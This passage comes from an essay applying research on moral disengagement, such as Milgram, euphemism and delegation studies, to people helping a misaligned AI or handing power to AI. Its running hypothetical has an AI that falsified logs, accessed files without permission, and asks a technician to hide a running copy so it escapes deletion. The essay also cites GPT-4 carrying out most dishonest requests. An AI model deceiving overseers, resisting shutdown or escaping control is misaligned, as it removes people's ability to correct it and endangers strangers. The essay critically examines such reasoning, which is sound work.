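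This goes further than Sutton's own words, which don't specify who would give up control or how much, so the speaker must be free to correct the new version. Someone who made the same comparison might reply that they only meant a gradual increase in freedom that people could take back. Their proposal would then be milder than the comparison suggested, because parents can't take back a child's adulthood.

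Another speaker might fully accept the plain version. In that case they understood the idea despite the comparison, and others should answer their view on its merits. But if a speaker rejects the plain version, can't point out a mistake in it and goes back to talking about children, the comparison is probably what makes the idea acceptable to them.

The technician's sentence was "I'm only keeping a backup." In plain words, it would be "I'm going to disobey an order to delete an AI that falsified its logs. I'll leave a copy running and disguise it so the engineers don't find it. If it spreads to other computers, it may be impossible to delete, and the people it harms will have had no say."

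If she recoils from the plain version, the word "backup" was making it easier for her to set aside her own standards against deceiving her employer and endangering strangers. If she still agrees, she needs another reason for making an exception, and she may have one.

However, rewriting a euphemism in plain terms doesn't fully cancel its influence. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) describes experiments with 3,081 people in which euphemisms for bribery and fraud made the offenses seem less serious and reduced the wish to punish them. Translating the euphemisms into plain terms weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The technician may therefore still judge her plan too leniently. She could show the plain version to a colleague who has never heard the plan called a backup, and compare the colleague's reaction with her own.

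### Plain words can be loaded too

Critics of ceding control also use loaded words. "Takeover" suggests that an AI seized power against people's will, which may be inaccurate if people gave it that power. The essay on successionism calls its opponents' ideas "virulent strains" and describes the people who adopt them as hosts. One reader objected that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement.

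People sometimes choose harsh words because they profit from them. In *Playing with words* (Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales, 2021), 332 people who stood to receive 50 cents, depending on another person's decision, chose how to describe the decision to that person. They chose "steal" more often than expected by chance. In a follow-up study, people who chose "steal" were more likely to expect the money than people who chose "boost".

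As Flusberg and colleagues point out, every message has to take some form, so no wording is completely neutral. But some wordings are more accurate than others. Suppose a hospital's staff agree to let an AI schedule the operating rooms for a month, and they can switch it off whenever they like. "Handing over the schedule" describes this well, and "takeover" would be misleading. If the hospital later removed the off switch, the same mild phrase would leave out the fact that the staff could no longer stop the system.

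The choice of details can also be biased. The plain version of the technician's sentence mentions the people who might be harmed but not the AI. She could fairly add that the AI may be able to suffer and that deleting every copy would be irreversible. The engineers would then have to add the same facts to their order, because "shut it down" may also be a euphemism.

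## Comparing AI rule with humanity's record

An act described in plain words can still look mild when compared with something worse. The technician relies on this when she compares one program on a spare machine with the species that humans have wiped out. A more ambitious version of this argument compares AI government with humanity's wars, corruption and cruelty, and concludes that people should let AI take over. The argument could be an excuse, but it could also be right.

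### Why a worse example makes an act look better

Advantageous comparison works through contrast. Bandura argues that the more flagrant the cruelty people compare their own conduct with, the kinder their conduct seems to them. Terrorists, for example, compare their attacks with the cruelties their own people have suffered, and see themselves as selfless martyrs.

Two further judgments help people move from "this is not so bad" to "this is right". They decide that peaceful options would fail, and so stop considering them. They also decide that the harm they do will prevent greater harm.

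Both judgments are sometimes true, but Bandura worries about how easily people get the second one wrong. The future is uncertain, and people who already prefer violence tend to see the threat as graver. They can justify attacking even a small threat by predicting that it will grow. The people who supply information about the threat may also favor a particular policy.

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested how comparisons with the past affect advice. He gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which a totalitarian state threatened a small country. Some students read a version with similarities to Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and others read one with similarities to the Vietnam War. The similarities were irrelevant, but according to Bandura's summary, students recommended more American intervention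 when the crisis resembled Munich.

A comparison can sway people without giving them a reason. In Gilovich's paper, sportswriters and football coaches rated invented players higher when the descriptions contained irrelevant comparisons with current professionals. The players seemed better because they resembled good ones. Contrast, which Gilovich did not test, would have made them seem worse. Bandura offers historical examples of contrast but no experiment.

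Gilovich's result still matters for AI, because people have no experience of government by AI and have to reason from analogies. Someone who likens the shutdown order to an execution is probably more likely to oppose it than someone who likens it to a recall of faulty brakes, though neither analogy is evidence of what this AI would do.

### The case for AI government

The case for AI rule starts from facts that are hard to dispute. Human governments fought two world wars within a single lifetime, killing tens of millions of people. Officials in many countries take bribes or steal money meant for hospitals. Politicians who face an election in two years have little reason to spend money on a danger thirty years away. No government gives animals a vote, and farmers slaughter tens of billions of land animals a year, many after short lives in crowded sheds.

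A defender of AI rule can argue that even an imperfect AI might lack the causes of these failures. It has no relatives to promote and no campaign to fund. It could consider every citizen's complaint, including those of people who can't afford a lobbyist, and it might give some weight to animals. Human rule also risks catastrophe, since a few leaders could start a nuclear war. Keeping humans in charge is therefore not automatically the safe choice, and this is the hardest part of the argument to answer.

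The entrepreneur Elon Musk comes close to this position. Dessewffy (2026), in *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, writes that in Musk's vision, people become "pet labradors" to a superintelligence that makes every meaningful decision for them. That is a critic's paraphrase, though, and someone can predict such a future without believing that humanity's record justifies it.

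### How many people want it?

Support for AI rule in polls depends heavily on how the question is worded. In a poll of young American voters, published in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), 41% supported taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI control of most public policy decisions. But the question opened with a statement that many Americans are unhappy with their officials, agencies and politicians, so respondents were given an advantageous comparison before they answered. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question only from "If AI continues to improve" onward, omitting that statement.

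In the same poll, 56% opposed and 35% favored giving an AI control of the world's largest militaries, even though the question mentioned the war in Ukraine and gave the purpose as reducing deaths from war.

Other pollsters have found much less support. The table includes results from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), the polling company YouGov, Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that surveys people around the world about AI.

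| Survey | Who answered | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters under 40, October–November 2025 | Should an advanced AI control most public policy decisions? | 41% yes, 49% no |
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Should AI play a role in decisions about how to govern the country? | 27% a big or small role, 60% none |
| YouGov | 1,287 US adults, December 2025 | What would you not trust AI to do, even in principle? | 63% chose making political decisions |
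| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, July–August 2026 | Should AI make the final decision on matters such as parole, loans or hiring, without supervision? | Under 10% yes for each |
| IE University | 3,010 adults in ten European countries, October 2025 | Would you prefer a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or a flawless AI boss? | 90.3% human, 9.7% AI |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 1,103 people in 69 countries, 2026 | How would you most like community decisions handled? | 3.7% by an AI on their behalf, 8.4% by a human on their behalf, 49.7% by themselves with an AI explaining the issues |

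An older result looks more favorable to AI rule. In 2021, 51% of Europeans supported giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm, according to The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI*. Humans would have kept the other seats, and the result came well before most people had used a chatbot.

Many people think an AI would govern well but still don't want it to govern. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, about ten times the share who wanted an AI to make community decisions. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. A widely shared reason was that humans are the ones affected. The participants were mostly young, urban and comfortable online, so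 they do not represent the world's population, though one might expect such a group to be unusually open to AI.

People may also be judging AI and politicians by different things. The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives. In CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo suggests this is because chatbots are always available, answer patiently and focus entirely on one user, while politicians often seem distant and self-interested. But politicians will disappoint somebody when they decide who pays more tax, and a chatbot helping someone with a tax form doesn't have to make that decision.

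An AI can also look better in such a comparison without improving, if people come to trust human government less. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans with substantial trust in federal information about elections and politics fell from 22% in 2024 to 13%. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens about AI alone, only 23% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

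### How to make the comparison fair

People who condemn humanity's record tend to cover thousands of years of it, whereas chatbots built on large language models have existed for only a few. If an AI has never governed, the fact that it has never started a war doesn't show that it would govern peacefully. A fair comparison would cover equal lengths of time and use a rate, such as deaths per million people per year. It would also count what people have done well, including the eradication of smallpox.

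Both sides must also meet the same standard. If corruption means abusing a trusted position and hiding the evidence, the AI in the data center has already committed it by opening files without permission and falsifying its logs. Calling this conduct a crime when an official does it but a technical fault when an AI does it would decide the comparison in advance.

The comparison should use an AI that people are likely to get. Comparing real politicians with an imaginary AI that is wise and impartial doesn't show that AI would rule better, because real politicians would also lose to an imaginary human government with those qualities. A likely AI ruler would come from a particular company and have flaws its makers had missed. If it gained power by deceiving the people in charge of it, that would be evidence of how it would treat anyone who later opposed it.

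Human government can improve too. Countries can strengthen their courts, protect people who report corruption and ban the cruelest kinds of farming. They can also use AI to inform voters while leaving the decisions to them, as about half of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants wanted. Someone who compares AI rule only with government as it is today assumes that reform will fail. That assumption is the first of the two judgments Bandura describes, and it needs evidence like any other prediction.

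### A calculation with invented numbers

A comparison should also count irreversible harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI rule would save 2 million lives a year, but that the handover has a 1% chance of going wrong and killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 1% of 8 billion, or 80 million lives, which is as many as AI rule would save in 40 years.

AI rule therefore looks like a bad bet over 20 years but a good one over a century. But if better human government could save 1.5 million lives a year without the 1% risk, AI rule would save only 500,000 more each year, and those extra lives would take 160 years to offset the expected loss.

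A defender of AI rule can also legitimately change the assumptions. If human rule carries a 1% risk of a war that kills everyone, and AI rule would remove that risk, the two risks cancel out and AI rule is ahead from the first year. But the answer then depends on two small probabilities that nobody knows how to measure, and anyone can get the result they want by adjusting one of them.

The calculation also understates how bad the worst case is. The expected loss of 80 million lives represents a 1% chance that nobody survives. Humanity would recover from a war that killed 80 million people, but after extinction no later generation would be born and nobody could correct the mistake.

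Even an AI that killed no one might be impossible to remove. People have got rid of bad governments by voting, rebelling or waiting for the ruler to die. An AI does not die of old age, and one that controlled the army and the police might never face a successful revolt.

Since people could still hand over power later, they should also consider waiting. Irreversibility is a strong reason for caution, but it doesn't justify every delay. In the example, a ten-year delay leads to 20 million more deaths. If research in those years reduced the risk from 1% to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall by 40 million lives and the delay would be worthwhile. If the risk fell only to 0.9%, the delay would save 8 million lives in expectation, fewer than the 20 million lost by waiting.

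### When the comparison is an excuse

A comparison with something worse can justify an act if the act would prevent the worse thing. A surgeon who amputates a leg to stop a fatal infection can fairly point out that death is worse than losing a leg. A shoplifter who says that bankers steal more may be right, but his shoplifting won't make them steal less.

It is useful to ask supporters of AI rule what would change their minds. People who have compared AI rule with human rule can name something, such as a higher risk of disaster or a reform that worked. If a supporter only cites another human atrocity, they probably haven't made the comparison and may simply feel contempt for people.

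The technician's remark about extinct species resembles the shoplifter's remark about bankers. Leaving the copy running won't bring back any species, and she has no reason to think it will save one. Her act is tiny compared with centuries of hunting and deforestation, but so are most murders, so the comparison doesn't excuse it.

Human government continues with all its faults whether or not she obeys the engineers, so they aren't asking her to choose between it and AI government. She might improve the argument by saying that AI would govern better than people do, but disobeying would leave an AI with a record of deceit running where its owners can't see it. To show that this copy would lead to fewer wars or less cruelty, she would have to explain how it would gain power and why it would then use it well. She would also be taking a risk on behalf of strangers, many of whom would refuse to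 let even a more accurate AI make their rules.

A better comparison is between her plan and her other options before morning. She could call the engineers and ask them to keep one copy in secure storage, switched off, while someone considers whether the AI can suffer. Somebody might steal the copy or start it again. But keeping it would avoid a permanent deletion without deceiving anyone, and the engineers could still delete it later. If she tells herself that they would never agree, and doesn't call, she has ruled out the peaceful option without trying it.

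## Passing responsibility to authorities, groups and machines

The technician could also admit that leaving the copy running is wrong but hold others mostly responsible for it. She displaces responsibility if she points to the AI that told her what to do, and diffuses it if she points to the hundreds of people who built the AI.

### Milgram's experiments

The best-known evidence on displaced responsibility comes from the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram began at Yale University in the early 1960s. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), he recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from a range of backgrounds. Each man believed he was helping with a study of memory. He played the "teacher", and a hired man in another room played the "learner". The teacher had to give the learner an electric shock for each word pair he got wrong, starting at 15 volts and rising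 in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, but the teachers didn't know that.

If a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter answered with up to four set phrases, such as "The experiment requires that you continue." According to Bandura, Milgram's participants also heard that the experimenter took full responsibility for the consequences. *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* reports that all 40 men went to at least 300 volts and 65% went to 450.

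Milgram then varied the situation, usually with 40 new participants each time. His book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) gives these results:

| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in another room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Teacher can hear the learner's protests | 62.5% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to force the learner's hand onto a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | just over 20% |
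| An apparently ordinary volunteer gives the orders | 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters give opposite orders | 0% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage himself | 2.5% |
| Someone else works the switch while the participant does a minor task | 92.5% |

When teachers could choose the voltage, only one in 40 went up to the maximum, so most of the men weren't looking for a chance to hurt someone. They needed an order, and orders worked best when a recognized authority gave them in person. The men obeyed less when they were closer to the victim. Obedience was highest among those who helped with the procedure but didn't press the switch.

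Milgram tested each condition on a small group, so *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants in total. Of these, 43.6% obeyed to the end. Obedience depended on how directive, legitimate and consistent the experimenter was, and how far away he was. It also depended on whether other people urged the participant to disobey, and on how direct, near and intimate the participant's relation to the learner was.

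More recent experiments support the point about distance. Dolinski tested 160 people and found that they obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was in the room. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 90% of participants who only tested the learner pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. Obedience tended to be lower when participants had first taught the learner something, though the results only partly confirmed this.

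Bandura takes Milgram's results as evidence of displacement of responsibility, but researchers still dispute why people obeyed. *Manufacturing Pessimism* argues that the bleak view of human nature is based on selective reporting.

### Duty without accountability

Bandura distinguishes a person's duty to superiors from accountability for the effects of their actions. The ideal official for a cruel government feels a strong duty but no accountability. A railway clerk, for example, might work late so that deportation trains leave on time, and think that what happens at their destination is none of his business. An official who felt no responsibility at all would be of little use, because he would work only while someone was watching.

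People who say they take their responsibilities seriously may feel responsible for being punctual, loyal and careful, but never ask whom their work harms.

Bandura also points out that real superiors rarely accept responsibility as openly as Milgram's experimenter did. They hint at what they want and avoid learning the details. During the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran, the secretary of state told a presidential adviser, "Just tell me what I need to know." If such a scheme becomes public, superiors can blame overzealous subordinates, while the subordinates say they did what their superiors wanted.

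Terpil's arms business depended on division of labor, which weakens accountability even when nobody gives an improper order, because people start to focus on doing their own job efficiently rather than on what the whole project does. Group decisions also weaken accountability, because each member can attribute the outcome to the others. In Bandura's shock experiment, people punished more harshly as a group. Bandura thinks disengagement is easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor see anyone suffer from it.

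*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) measured how responsible people feel when they follow orders, which obedience rates don't show. Groups of three women took turns as commander, agent and victim, using real shocks. In some rounds the agent freely chose whether to shock the victim and earned €0.05 per shock. In others the commander told her what to do, and both earned €0.05 per shock. As agents, the women rated their own responsibility at 89% when they had chosen freely and 41% when they had followed orders, although they pressed the key themselves in both cases. As commanders, they rated it at 81.5%.

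The women also estimated the time between the agent's key press and a tone that followed it. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel that they caused the outcome. Agents gave longer estimates under orders than without them (487 milliseconds against 437), which suggests that they felt less in control. Commanders gave almost the same estimates when they issued orders as when they merely watched (477 and 475), which suggests that they did not gain the sense of control that the agents lost. This measure is indirect, however, and the commanders' own ratings contradict it.

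Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, studied the kind of intermediary Bandura described. Participants in a brain scanner either decided whether a victim received a shock or passed on the experimenter's decision. In both roles, someone else pressed the button. Brain regions associated with empathy responded equally in the two roles, but more weakly than in people who had pressed the button themselves. The comparison is rough because only 23 people provided usable scans and the button-pressers came from an earlier experiment. The result fits Bandura's view that people feel less for a victim when somebody else carries out the final act, even if they made the decision themselves.

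### Letting a machine do the cheating

A machine can also do the final act. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants played a version of Leib and colleagues' die-rolling game, with ten private rolls and one US cent for every point reported. In an experiment with 597 people, some reported the numbers themselves and the others had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

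| Who reported | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reported each roll | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose a set of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated or always six | About 50% |
| A machine with a goal | Set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

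In a second experiment with 801 other people, those offered a machine could instead report the numbers themselves. About half chose the machine, and their honesty rates were very similar.

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they could deny, even to themselves, that they had asked for the cheating. Writing "when I roll a one, report a six" is asking for a specific lie, but someone who turns a dial toward profit has only expressed a preference and can tell herself that the machine decided how to satisfy it.

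But deniability can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 percentage points when people wrote explicit rules, which leave nothing to deny. The researchers hadn't expected this. People may feel better about ordering a lie than about telling one. Participants who wrote rules also had to decide whether to cheat only once, while those who reported for themselves had to decide, and face their conscience, ten times.

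The figure of 15% may also exaggerate the dishonesty. The researchers counted six of the dial's seven settings as cheating, so people who turned it at random would have looked honest only 14% of the time. But random choices can't explain the full result, because they would have led only about 14% of people to cheat as much as possible. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who set a goal did so. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

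Köbis and colleagues tested whether people find it easier to ask a machine than a person to do wrong. They had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. By the participants' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and they did not ask the AI for significantly more of it. In another experiment, participants had to declare their earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. There the researchers did find a small difference, as people wanted the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85%.

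How people gave the instruction therefore mattered more. Putting a dishonest request into words seems to restrain them, whether the listener is a person or a machine. In Caspar's 2022 experiments, commanders' sense of agency was likewise no different when a robot carried out their orders than when a human did.

Human agents were less likely than GPT-4 to carry out dishonest requests. In the die-roll task, they carried out 42% of the fully dishonest requests, even though refusing lost them money, while GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4. GPT-4 is an old model by now, and current ones may refuse more often. Still, some people will refuse, so a person who needs human helpers has to find willing ones.

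In a further experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its earlier reports, so they could get a dishonest report without asking for one. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

Helping a misaligned AI could work in the same way. The AI in the data center has asked the technician to leave one copy running under a false name. It might do better with a vaguer request, such as asking for a password and saying that it will "sort things out" by morning. She could then give it the means to escape without deciding that it should. This is a guess based on games played for a few cents, but it suggests a useful check. The technician should write out each step she expects the AI to take with the password. If she would refuse to order those steps, she shouldn't hand over the password.

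### Taking orders from a machine

In Köbis's experiments, people gave orders to a machine, whereas the technician would be following a machine's orders. The evidence on whether people follow such orders is mixed.

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński repeated a milder version of Milgram's experiment, with ten buttons and a supposed maximum of 150 volts (*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, 2023). A robot gave the orders to 20 people and a professor gave them to another 20. In each group, 90% pressed all ten buttons, according to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*.

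With 20 people per group, the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. The robot also worked in a university laboratory, where participants could reasonably assume that scientists had approved its instructions. They may have been obeying the university, and no such institution backs the technician's AI.

People will also follow a pointless rule from an AI. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins that disappeared one per second. Participants could press a button at any time and keep ten cents for each remaining coin. The rule was to wait until a sign changed. Following it cost them $1.20 and benefited nobody. When the rule came from ChatGPT, 64.3% followed it, compared with 63.9% when it came from another participant.

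Neither following nor breaking the rule would have hurt anyone, so the experiment shows deference rather than a willingness to do harm. Participants who felt closer to whoever had set the rule, human or AI, were more inclined to follow it when they thought others would follow it or expected them to. This is relevant to the technician, who likes the AI.

Other results suggest that machines have less authority than people, at least at work. In four experiments with a total of 1,701 participants, people were less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI supervisor's *ethical* advice less, because they worry less about being judged by it. The advice had more influence when people saw the AI as more human. SWPS University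 reports that people also worked more slowly and less effectively under a robot's supervision. The simplest explanation is that an AI supervisor has less influence whatever it asks for, rather than that people are especially wary of machines that ask them to do wrong.

None of this shows whether obeying a machine makes people feel less responsible. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) suggests they may feel more responsible when working with one. In one experiment, 302 people imagined that they had approved bank loans with either an AI or a colleague, and that an audit had found the team responsible for discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their own responsibility at 48 when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a human. In three further experiments, with about 1,500 people in total, the human's share of responsibility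 was 9 to 14 points higher when the teammate was an AI.

Participants judged themselves in two of the four experiments and another employee in one. In the remaining experiment, some judged themselves and others judged an employee. The effect appeared in all four, so it wasn't only a matter of judging other people harshly. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it partly to participants' belief that the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague would, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently.

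The evidence is too weak to conclude that the technician will feel fully responsible. The participants only imagined the situation, and the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. The AI was a teammate that gave no orders. Participants also assigned responsibility after a mistake they hadn't chosen to make, whereas the technician has to decide whether to do something she suspects is wrong.

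Their explanation might even predict the opposite in her case, because an AI that falsifies its logs and asks for help to survive seems far more autonomous than a program that checks loan applications. In the experiments in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, people led to see more of a mind in an AI blamed it more when something went wrong. A sympathizer who sees the AI as someone may therefore find it easier to shift blame to it. But in the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, people who had read advice to lie held themselves mostly responsible, even when the advice came from an AI.

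### "Someone else would do it"

A person can also feel less responsible by thinking, "If I don't do it, someone else will." This is sometimes just an excuse, but it is also a factual claim, and it can matter if it is true.

People who justify working on a harmful project by saying that someone else would do it anyway often treat a likely replacement as a certain one. Suppose a project needs one engineer and would kill 1,000 people. If there is a 90% chance that another engineer would take the job and do it equally well, refusing saves 100 lives in expectation. That is fewer than the 1,000 it first appears to save, but still a great deal.

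The economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested how such reasoning affects behavior in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). Participants who decided alone could take money and let a mouse be killed, or give up the money and save the mouse. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice that would all be killed if even one member took the money. Significantly more people took the money in groups than alone, and a main reason was their beliefs about whether their own choice would matter.

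Those beliefs were reasonable. If each of the other seven members has an even chance of taking the money, the chance that all seven refuse is only 1 in 128, so one person's refusal almost certainly won't save the mice. A participant who took the money for this reason wasn't necessarily deceiving himself. But when everyone reasons this way, the mice die even though no one person's choice made a difference.

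Under the strict definition in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025), a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it no matter what others did. Suppose two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both factories pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by stopping, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion.

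In many American states, by contrast, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, each can truthfully say that they couldn't have guaranteed his survival alone. Under this definition, nobody is responsible for his death, which Jiang and Naumov call a responsibility gap. They also mention another view, under which both are responsible because either refusal was enough to ensure the execution. That seems closer to how most people would judge a governor who refused to save an innocent man.

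Replaceability is a valid consideration when someone has good evidence that a replacement would do as much harm just as soon, and when the only objection to the act is its results. A shopkeeper who sells a legal but unhealthy snack can fairly point out that the shop next door sells it too. But many people object to lying and betrayal whatever the results. Most of us would think badly of someone who sold a friend's secret to a newspaper, even if the secret was likely to come out anyway.

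Some people go further and say that their involvement reduces the harm, because whoever replaced them would be worse. A chemist might join a weapons laboratory to slow its work. This can be a good reason, and it is easy to check after a year or two by asking her which work she has delayed.

### "It's inevitable"

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil wrote that people can only choose whether to hasten the AI revolution themselves. In their essay *The future of AI is already written*, they argue more broadly that technology develops in an order people discover rather than choose. As evidence, they point out that separate inventors have often had the same idea at about the same time, and that civilizations with no contact developed many of the same technologies. They conclude that AI will eventually automate the whole economy, because anyone who holds back will lose to those who don't.

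Their examples are good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable, but weaker evidence that people can't control what happens to an invention afterwards. In the 1980s, governments agreed to phase out useful chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they largely succeeded. A defender of the essay could reply that manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, while nothing would substitute for AI that does all human work. That is a fair point, and the strong incentive to build such AI makes the outcome harder to prevent, but it doesn't make it inevitable.

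Even if the outcome is certain, its timing and the safeguards around it may not be. Similarly, the fact that a victim would have died eventually is not a defense to murder.

The belief that AI will inevitably take over also sits uneasily with working hard to help it, since an inevitable takeover doesn't need help. People who help anyway, except perhaps those who want to be on the winning side, must think they are changing something, such as how soon it happens or who benefits, and they are responsible for that change.

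### Whose decision is it?

Deferring to someone who knows more can be sensible. The technician presumably follows her doctor's advice without checking the research. But a doctor can lose her license for reckless advice and doesn't usually depend on the patient for her own survival. The AI stands to gain from the technician's help and will not have to answer to the people it harms.

To find out whether she is displacing responsibility, she could imagine that the AI's message ended instead with "This is your decision, and I will tell the investigators so," while the facts about the AI, the danger and the order stayed the same. She should also imagine that the investigators had no power to punish her, because fear of punishment could change her decision by itself. If she would then no longer leave the copy running, she was counting on the AI to take the blame.

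In the version of Milgram's experiment in which two experimenters disagreed, everyone stopped before the highest voltage. The participants probably wanted to stop, and the disagreement gave them permission. The technician's employer and the AI also disagree, but she is tempted to help, so their disagreement may give her permission to help.

She is right that hundreds of people built the AI, and they share the blame for its existence. But the engineers among them have now ordered its deletion. If hers is the only copy still running by morning, that will be because of what she did tonight, no matter how many people worked on it before.

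She could also tell herself that somebody else is bound to save a copy. The AI's request is some evidence against this, since an AI with a reliable helper would have less reason to risk asking her. But it may have sent the same message to fifty people, and she can't find out whether it did. The more likely it is that somebody else will save the AI, the less harm she does by saving it, but also the less good. So she can't claim to be rescuing the AI and also say that her copy makes no difference.

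## Discounting harms that are uncertain, delayed or widely spread

Someone can accept full responsibility for an act and still feel no guilt if they think it will do no harm. The technician tells herself that nobody has shown that an idle copy hurts anyone. This may be honest doubt or distortion of consequences.

Bandura describes distortion as a series of fallbacks. People who do harm for gain or under pressure avoid facing the harm or minimize it, and if minimizing doesn't work, they can attack the evidence. A factory owner whose waste runs into a river might first avoid walking downstream, then say that a few dead fish are normal, and finally hire an expert to find fault with the laboratory tests. Avoidance alone was enough for Terpil, the arms dealer, who said of the consequences, "You have to blank it off."

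People find it harder to discount harm they can see. Bandura thinks a single photograph of a girl burned by napalm probably did more to turn Americans against the Vietnam War than countless written reports. This is his judgment, not a measurement, but it fits Milgram's finding that people obeyed less when they were closer to the victim. The harm a misaligned AI might do is especially hard to picture because it may never happen, may come years later, and would fall on people the helper has never met.

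### Doubt as an excuse

Uncertainty is a good reason to give a harm less weight, but it is hard to tell how much less. Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, found a way to measure when people discount uncertain harms too much. She had 100 Stanford students choose between payments to themselves and payments to the American Red Cross. She first found the donation that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves, which was about $17 on average. Then she made some of the payments risky.

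In some choices both payments went to the charity, one certain and one risky, so the students had nothing to gain by exaggerating the risk. In those choices, students valued the donation 8% less when there was a 5% chance that the charity would get nothing. When the alternative was money for themselves, the same chance made them value it 32% less.

The students also gave less weight to risk when that favored them. A 50% chance of getting nothing reduced the value they placed on their own payment by about half when they compared it with certain money for themselves, but by only 40% when they compared it with a certain donation. Comparing your own money with a charity's is hard, so confusion could explain some odd answers, but it is less clear why confusion would favor the students both times.

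The main results come from only 57 students, because most of the others would not give up $10 even for a donation of $30. Exley found the same pattern in a smaller group who chose between money for themselves and money for another student.

### Not wanting to know

Exley's excuse-makers were also more likely to avoid finding out how their choices affected someone else. Psychologists and economists call this willful ignorance, and they usually study it with a game from Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*. The participant chooses between two options, and the game has two versions:

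| Option | Participant gets | Other person gets, version 1 | Other person gets, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants chose between two options that affected their own payment and another person's. Option A always paid the participant a dollar more. In version 1 it was unfair to the other person, and in version 2 it was best for both people. Participants knew what they would get themselves but not which version they were playing. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't click.

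Someone who cares only about money has no reason to click either, so the 44% who didn't were not all trying to avoid guilt. It is more telling that people who had to click to see the payoffs behaved less generously than a group who knew them from the start. Some of those who didn't look would presumably have been fair if they had known.

*Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009), a comment on the original paper, confirmed its finding in a double-blind experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined results from 6,531 people, 40% of whom avoided information they could easily have had. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they were given it.

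How many people stay ignorant depends heavily on the setting, with the share ranging from 16% to 73% in the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared. In one experiment, it fell sharply when participants had to choose actively whether to see the information, and fell further when they were shown it unless they declined. Some people probably weren't paying attention. Time pressure made ignorance more common, which matters for people who have to decide on a short deadline. A few studies, including some with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

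People also find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it, as *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* points out. A sympathizer whose friends all dismiss talk of dangerous AI as hype will seldom hear anything that makes her want to check whether they are right.

### Doubt that makes people more careful

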